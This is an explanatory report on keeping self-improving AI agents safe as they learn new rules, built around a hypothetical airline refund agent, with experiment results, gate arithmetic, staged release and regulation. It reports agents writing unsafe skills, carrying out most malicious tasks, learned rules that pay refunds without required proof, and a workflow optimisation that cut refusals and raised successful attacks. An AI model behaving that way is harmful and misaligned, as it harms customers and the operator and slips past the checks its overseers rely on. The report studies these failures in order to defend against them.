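Safety held up in several cases. No agent using the SkillOpt learning method caused harm in the new session, according to the main judge. SkillOpt had written very unsafe skills for the OpenClaw agent, but the agent never retrieved them, so its good result is little evidence that it would be safe on the next task. Average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones.

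That last result is compatible with the finding that harmless experience reduces safety, because the two studies test different things. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether agents do harm when nobody asks for it. Learning from ordinary work appears to cause much less of the second problem. The 1.5% figure may be too low, though. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, the harm rate was already 16.0% before any malicious task, and it rose to 35.3% after three such tasks and 41.3% after nine.

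### What SafeEvolve costs

Mao and colleagues also propose SafeEvolve, which supervises skills when the agent writes them and when it uses them. It has three main parts:

- **Auditing.** A model reads each proposed skill along with its history, gives it a risk score and marks unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. The repaired skill replaces the proposal only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the proposal enters the library unchanged, with the audit attached.
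- **Attribution.** After a harmful outcome, SafeEvolve records a mark against every skill that the agent had retrieved for the task.
- **Retirement.** A skill leaves the library once its marks or its risk score reach a limit, or once its estimated usefulness falls too low.

A variant called SafeEvolve-UP also replays a small set of harmless tasks before it accepts a repair, to check that the skill is still useful. The table gives average results on OpenClaw for two learning methods, with 150 tasks in the new session for each row. SecureClaw is an existing tool that uses fixed rules to tighten the agent's security settings. The "usefulness only" version manages the library as SafeEvolve does, but without safety information.

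| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest harm, but its task completion rate was 12.7 points lower than the unprotected agent's. The usefulness-only version achieved more than three quarters of that reduction in harm and completed far more tasks than SafeEvolve. Retirement seems to have an especially poor tradeoff. With it, the agent completed 30 fewer tasks and caused harm in only two fewer, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

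On these figures, SecureClaw seems a better choice than either version of SafeEvolve. It allowed one more harmful task than SafeEvolve but completed 29 more harmless ones. The argument for SafeEvolve is that it takes unsafe skills out of use, whereas an agent with SecureClaw still retrieves them in a quarter of its tasks and relies on other defences to stop the harm. Attribution made no difference to harm in the new session, but without it, harm on ordinary tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

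None of this taught the agent to refuse malicious tasks. During learning, it carried out 66.0% of them with SafeEvolve and 70.4% without it. The airline would therefore need separate protection against harmful requests, such as a contract on the refund tool.

### Ten small losses

Small allowed losses can add up in a safety score, as they can in SEAL's audit. Suppose the original airline agent responds safely in 96% of the cases in a safety suite. The gate allows each candidate to score 1 point lower than the latest incumbent, so that noise doesn't block every update. If ten updates in a row each lose 1 point, the score falls to 86% even though every update passed this check.

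| Version | Safe responses | Compared with the latest incumbent | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | – | – |
| After update 1 | 95% | −1 | −1 |
| After update 2 | 94% | −1 | −2 |
| After update 3 | 93% | −1 | −3 |
| After update 10 | 86% | −1 | −10 |

All ten pass, but the agent now responds unsafely in 14% of cases instead of 4%. If $s_0$ is the original score and $\varepsilon$ the allowed loss, the gate guarantees only that after $k$ updates

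$$s_k \ge s_0 - k\varepsilon.$$

With a further rule that no version may score more than 2 points below the original, the gate would have stopped the third update.

Comparing the updated agent with the original also makes the loss easier to detect. Suppose one update breaks 2% of test cases, meaning the agent no longer handles them safely, and fixes 1%. The team needs about 2,350 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result. By the tenth update, the agent might have broken 12% of cases and fixed 2% relative to the original, and about 110 cases would be enough. A test suite much too small to detect the loss from each update can still detect the combined loss.

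Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this kind of decline, the bio-creep mentioned earlier. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last one approved. In the simulation, a manufacturer keeps modifying a program that separates sick patients from healthy ones. A modification may lose up to 5 points on either of two accuracy measures if it improves the other. Each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the next does the reverse, so every two approvals lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared proposals only with the latest approved version, both measures ended far below their starting values. Comparing proposals with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

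Comparing candidates only with the original is not enough either. In another of their simulations, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A regulator who compared proposals only with the original did worst, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. The airline should therefore compare each candidate with the original, the latest incumbent and the safest version so far. It also needs some absolute limits, since the original agent may have had faults.

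Medical regulation includes a version of this idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes to a device that uses AI, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. If a manufacturer later seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with that one, the FDA's December 2024 guidance requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes under the plan. According to StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, the plan must also assess the combined effect of all the changes and how they interact.

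### Harmless parts that combine badly

Rules can also combine badly, so losses don't always add up neatly. Suppose the airline's agent learns these two:

- "Don't ask for a document that is already on file."
- "When a customer mentions a document, add a note about it to the booking."

With only the first rule, the agent still asks for a doctor's letter unless the airline has received one. With only the second, it makes a note and then asks for the letter. With both rules, the agent makes a note when a customer writes "I have a doctor's letter", then finds that note on file and pays.

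If $s_0$ is the share of cases that the agent handles safely with neither rule, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the shares with one rule each, and $s_{AB}$ the share with both, the interaction is

$$I = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0.$$

If the agent handles every case safely with neither rule or just one, but only 40% of cases safely with both, the interaction is −60 percentage points. Testing each rule separately would show no loss.

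Harmless parts can combine into an unsafe system, and the clearest experimental example is a coding agent's workflow. Shao and colleagues had a program optimise the workflow using ordinary programming tasks. The program settled on a common design in which the agent makes three attempts and a separate step combines them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed solution, which could also be the most harmful.

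A simple calculation gives nearly the same refusal rate. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent refuses only when all three attempts do, it will refuse in

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of cases. The attempts are probably not independent, since they answer the same request, so the close match may be partly luck. But it shows how a sensible way to improve code can also remove most refusals. Telling the combining step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

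There is much less evidence about pairs of learned rules. Zhao and colleagues found that more memories make an agent less safe, which could result from harmful interactions or from many small separate effects. The decline that Tayebati and colleagues observed could also have either cause.

### A safety check for the whole agent

The airline therefore needs a safety suite separate from its regression suite. Updates with identical task scores can differ in safety, as the DoppelVet experiments showed, so the suite has to measure safe behaviour directly. It should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every request.

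| Kind of case | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A man asks for his ex-wife's itinerary | Correct refusals at most 2 points below the original |
| Request that needs a question first | A refund on a fare that requires a letter | No confirmed payment without the letter |
| Tempting shortcut | A customer threatens a bad rating unless she gets a refund she isn't owed | No confirmed refund that the airline doesn't owe |
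| Harmless request that looks suspicious | A mother asks for the itinerary of a child whose ticket she booked | Wrongful refusals at most 2 points above the original |

The team should set these limits before the first update and keep them fixed. If each new version became the standard for the next, the allowed losses would add up again. When the refund policy changes, people should relabel the affected cases and rerun the original agent on them.

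The test has to cover everything the agent has learned so far. The team loads the complete store, including the candidate update, and starts each case with no earlier chat. The normal search then chooses which rules the agent receives. If the team inserted the new rule by hand, the test would miss how it affects the other rules and whether it appears in chats where it doesn't belong. The team should also run the same cases with an empty store. If the airline has meanwhile switched to a new language model, this separates the model's effect from that of the learned rules.

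The team also needs cases that test rules in combination. There are usually too many pairs to test them all, so the team has to choose. The most promising pairs are rules that the search often returns together, rules that use the same tool, and rules where one writes information that the other relies on, as with the notes about letters. For each pair, the team runs the same cases with neither rule, with each rule alone, and with both.

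The full test should run before any update that affects money or personal data goes live. For other updates, it should run at regular intervals. These regular tests matter because repeated selection also changes what the agent proposes later, as Chen and colleagues point out.

If the agent exceeds a limit on how much safety it can lose relative to the original agent, the latest update may have caused only the last small part of that loss. The team can search for the cause by testing the agent with each half of its learned rules and, if one half fails, dividing that half again. If both halves pass but all the rules together fail, the harm comes either from small losses spread over both halves or from rules that are dangerous only in combination. Rejecting the latest update would then leave most of the problem in place, and the team may have to undo updates that it approved long ago.

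## Deciding on release and being able to undo it

The acceptance gate uses the test results to decide what to do with an update. It rejects an update that breaches a hard limit, and it keeps the incumbent if the evidence is too thin. Updates that look good are harder, because somebody must decide whether the platform may release them by itself and what happens if the tests were wrong.

### When an update may go live unattended

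Wang and Qi propose a rule with two conditions. An update $\iota$ that a verifier $v$ has approved may go live without human sign-off only if

$$g(\iota) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(v) \ge \sigma_{\min}.$$

Here $g$ is 0 if the platform kept the old version and can undo the update by writing that version back. It is 1 if the platform has to generate an undo and submit it for approval. The second condition requires the verifier's measured strength $\sigma$ to be above a threshold that the team sets according to how much harm a bad update would do. If $g$ or $\sigma$ is unknown, the platform leaves the decision to a person. A measured strength is no longer valid once the verifier's model or settings change.

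Releasing updates safely requires both a strong verifier and a saved copy of the old version. Even a strong verifier sometimes approves a bad update, which can't be undone without the saved copy. If a weak verifier kept approving bad updates, the agent would switch back and forth between versions without getting better.

| Update on Wang and Qi's platform | Way back | Verifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
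| Edit to a prompt, tool definition or skill | Write back the old text | Measured and strong enough | May go live unattended |
| New weights, old ones kept | Switch back to the old weights | A learned judge that can fail silently | Needs human sign-off |
| New weights, old ones overwritten | Generate an undo and have it approved | Any | Needs human sign-off |

In the second row, sign-off is needed because the judge is weak, even though the update is easy to undo. Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, so their verdicts on weights, tools and skills follow from the definitions and are untested. The rule also comes from a single company's platform.

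It also assumes that a person will judge the referred updates better than the verifier would, which Wang and Qi did not measure. An employee who approves every referral has a verifier strength of zero, just like a judge that passes every run. The airline can check this by slipping a few known harmful updates into the referrals and counting how many the employee rejects.

### What a rollback restores

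Wang and Qi tested the first condition on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. They counted the tasks that had the same outcome after an undo as before the update. Because agents vary from run to run, they also ran the unchanged agent twice to see how often the outcomes of the two runs matched.

| Test | Result | Unchanged agent, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt written back (20 tasks) | 95% of outcomes the same | 95% the same |
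| Three regenerated undos (30 tasks) | 75%, 83% and 90% the same | 98% the same |
| Three approved updates while live (50 tasks) | 24%, 28% and 24% of outcomes changed | 8% changed |

Writing back the saved prompt restored the old behaviour to within the noise. This was expected, since the text was identical, but it provides a baseline for the other results. For the regenerated undos, the researchers hid the old prompt and asked the program that writes the updates to reverse the change. All three undos left the agent measurably different from the original, but they were close rewrites of one another, so they test only one kind of undo. The gate rejected all three.

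The last row matters most to customers. While they were live, the three updates changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the noise. Of the tasks that flipped, 18 went from failure to success and 20 went the other way, so the average score barely moved. A rollback doesn't change these outcomes, because customers have already received them. At the airline, for example, restoring the old rules takes a second but doesn't recover a refund that has already been paid. The updates may also have affected more than these figures show, since the measure covers only the 50 benchmark tasks.

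In these tests, nothing else changed between the update and the undo, but a self-improving agent keeps learning. Suppose the airline withdraws a rule after three weeks, during which the agent has learned four other rules. Restoring the complete saved copy of the store discards those four as well. Deleting only the bad rule keeps them, but it produces a combination that nobody has tested, which makes it a new candidate. It is safer to restore the saved copy at once and then test the four rules again without the bad one.

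The traces need the same care, because the agent could relearn the withdrawn rule from the successes recorded in them. If the team labels each trace with the version that produced it, they can set aside all the traces from the withdrawn version and any lessons drawn from them.

### Releasing in stages

A rollback can't undo what has already happened to customers, so it makes sense to release an update to only a few of them at first. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends testing changes offline and then releasing them gradually. It advises against letting agents modify themselves while they run, because a bad automatic update can reach every running copy at once. The reasoning is sound, though the guidance includes no measurements.

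| Stage | Who answers the customer | What it can detect that stored cases can't | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The incumbent | Today's mix of requests, and the chats in which the new rule turns up | Whatever would follow once the candidate acts differently |
| Limited traffic | The candidate, for a random share of customers | Customers' real reactions, and faults in the live systems | Most rare failures, and reactions to a rule that has become widely known |
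| Full release with monitoring | The candidate | Rarer and delayed harm | Failures that nobody reports or looks for |

In a *shadow run*, the candidate receives each live request alongside the incumbent, but the platform blocks its payments and discards its replies. This is log replay on fresh requests, so it has the same limitation, but it can cover every chat without risk to anyone. If the search retrieves the medical rule in 900 chats a month when only 200 customers mention an illness, a shadow run will reveal that within days. The platform must keep the shadow traces out of the agent's memory, or the agent will learn from refunds it never paid.

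In the limited release, the candidate answers a random share of customers. The airline should assign each customer, rather than each chat, to a version, because someone who writes twice could otherwise get both. As in the regression tests, it should also switch off learning in both versions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They ran into new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The example concerns a new model, not a learned rule, but the airline could treat a failed trial the same way and turn each failure into a permanent test case.

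### How much traffic a rare failure needs

A small trial catches common faults quickly but almost always misses rare ones. The airline needs about $3/r$ chats for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate $r$, by the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ limit. The table shows how long that takes with 200 illness requests a month.

| Failure rate | Chats needed | With a tenth of the requests | With all of them |
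|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 1% | 300 | 15 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12.5 years | 15 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 125 years | 12.5 years |

These figures assume that somebody recognises every failure. If monitoring catches only half, the figures double. Comparing two versions that both fail sometimes takes even longer. For an 80% chance of telling a 4% failure rate from a 2% one, the airline needs about 2,300 chats if it splits them evenly between the versions, and about 8,000 if the candidate gets only a tenth.

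A staged release is therefore a poor defence against failures that are both rare and serious. The airline should make such failures impossible where it can, for example with a contract on the refund tool.

### When to stop

The team should write down its stopping conditions before the trial starts. Some failures, such as a confirmed refund without a required letter, justify stopping after a single case. For less serious errors, the airline needs a rule that doesn't stop the trial because of bad luck and still works if the team checks the results every day. The e-values used for accepting updates can also provide this rule.

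Suppose that audits put the incumbent's rate of wrongful refunds at 2%, and that the team wants to catch a candidate with a rate of 10%. The team starts with a value of 1. It multiplies this value by $0.10/0.02 = 5$ for each wrongful refund and by $0.90/0.98 \approx 0.92$ for each correctly handled chat, and stops the trial when the value reaches 20. Two wrongful refunds in the first four chats, or three in the first 24, would be enough to stop it. If the candidate's true rate is 2% or lower, the chance of ever stopping by mistake is at most 5%.

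If the true rate of wrongful refunds is 10%, the trial would stop after about 40 to 50 chats on average, and the airline would have paid four or five wrongful refunds by then. It would have paid about as many if the candidate had answered every illness request, but within days instead of over two months. Limiting the candidate to a small share of traffic therefore reduces the damage mainly when failures are discovered late. If an audit finds wrongful refunds only after a month, a candidate that answers every illness request will have made about 20 of them by then, compared with two if it answers a tenth.

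Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and a way for users to report problems, with each report linked to its trace. They also suggest trying to correct a failing run before rolling anything back. That is sensible when a tool times out, but it's the wrong response to a payment made under a learned rule, because the system will apply the same rule in the next chat. AWS adds that the feedback system needs its own alarms, since a day without reported failures may only mean that the reports stopped arriving.

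Stopping the candidate also affects customers in the middle of a chat. If the candidate has just promised a refund and the incumbent takes over, the customer may then have to provide a letter. It is better to pass these chats to an employee.

### The decision on the medical rule

The original medical rule should not be released because it breached the hard limit on refunds without a required letter. The decision is harder for the narrowed rule, which lets the agent pay without documents only on fares that don't require a letter. It passed its near-miss tests, and the platform has the old version on file. Its verifier can check whether a fare requires a letter, but nobody has measured whether it can recognise a made-up illness, and there is no trusted reference for that. Under Wang and Qi's rule, the platform should refuse to release the update unattended. The airline's own gate would refer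 the update to a person anyway, because the rule moves money.

That person has to decide whether the airline really means to pay without proof on these fares, which no test can settle. If it does, the incumbent was wrong whenever it asked for a letter, and the new rule corrects the mistake. If it doesn't, the airline should change its fare conditions before it changes the agent.

The savings from the rule give little reason to hurry its release. Suppose that 120 of the 200 monthly illness requests involve these fares and that the incumbent needlessly asks for a letter in 30 of those 120. If handling each letter costs €5, the rule saves €150 a month, less than the €200 cost of one additional false claim. The better argument for the rule is that sick customers would no longer have to send a letter that isn't required.

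If the airline does want to follow its fare conditions, a three-month trial seems reasonable once the candidate has passed the full safety suite. The candidate would handle about 180 requests if half of these customers were assigned to it. If audits found no wrongful refunds among those requests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.7%, assuming the audits catch every wrongful refund.

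The trial would also need to compare the total number of illness claims on these fares with earlier months. Comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal a rise in false claims, because customers decide to claim an illness before they know which version will answer. If a typical month has 120 claims, chance alone would move the count by about 11, so the trial could detect a jump to 160 but not a rise of ten. Customers who cancel because of illness and then fly somewhere else on the same dates would be another warning sign.

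### How regulators handle systems that change

Regulators of medical devices and other risky products face a similar problem, because they approve a particular version of a system that the manufacturer then wants to improve. The American solution is the *predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

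- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one, but it must make them exactly as planned, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

This works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining a model on more recent scans. An agent that writes its own rules is harder to cover because nobody knows what it will write, but a plan can still set boundaries. If the airline had such a regulator, its plan might allow learned rules that change the order of questions or narrow an existing permission, and exclude any rule that creates a new permission to pay. Those terms would have excluded the original medical rule before anyone tested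 it.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some products covered by EU safety law. An agent that handles airline refunds probably isn't one of them. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that point.

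These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, examines when a change might count as a substantial modification. Changes to text alone may qualify, since the paper lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk. It also describes an employer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the past year's applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether that is a substantial modification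 depends largely on which changes the provider anticipated in the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to define those changes broadly.

Another of CERRE's examples shows how a change can stay within an approved plan and still do harm. A planned update makes a hospital program better at estimating the risk of surgery for elderly patients. A second program uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and its alarms may become less reliable even though the program itself has not changed. The same could happen between two agents that read each other's notes, or between two learned rules in one agent.

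Under existing EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. For a learned rule, most of the work is finding out what it affects. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers the requirements unclear for medical devices that keep learning after they reach the market, and the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

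### Approving the procedure or each update

Both systems let a regulator approve a procedure for making changes instead of approving each change separately. A company that runs a self-improving agent has the same choice.

A person who approves each update may notice a problem in its wording that no measure covers. But a tired reviewer with 50 proposals a week may approve nearly all of them.

If the company approves the procedure, people spend their time on the test cases, the thresholds and the verifier, and every later update benefits from that work. But a fault in the procedure also affects every update. When Wang and Qi's diversity gate collapsed, a person checking individual training sets might have noticed that one task dominated, while someone who had approved the gate once would have had no reason to look again.

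Approval of an update procedure should cover only certain kinds of update and lapse when the language model, the verifier or the tools change. It should also limit the total loss relative to the original agent. People should still read a random sample of the updates that went live automatically. If they examine 60 and find none harmful, the true share of harmful updates could still be as high as 5%, or higher if they failed to recognise harm in the sample.

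For the airline, I would base the type of approval on what an update can do. Rules about tone or the order of questions can go through an approved procedure, but a named person should approve any rule that creates or widens a permission to pay.

### What OpenAI's documents cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

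The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI limits the guidelines to reinforcement learning and excludes the internal and external deployment of models, so they do not cover updates learned in deployment. Some of the measures would still suit a self-improving agent. Storing transcripts so that they cannot be edited later would help the airline trace where a bad rule came from. Another measure is an alert that calls an employee and automatically pauses the run.

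OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it becomes available to the public. Both reviews are tied to the model's stage. If an airline's agent writes itself a new refund rule, the model inside it stays the same and doesn't enter a new stage, so the rule doesn't obviously trigger either review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise defines its scope by the models the company has deployed.

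That leaves whoever runs the agent to do the check. Wang and Qi's rule and the AWS guidance are written for these operators and deal directly with changes derived from an agent's own work, but neither provides for an outside reviewer. Huo and colleagues list the question of who audits an agent's changes to its own behaviour among the unsolved research problems.
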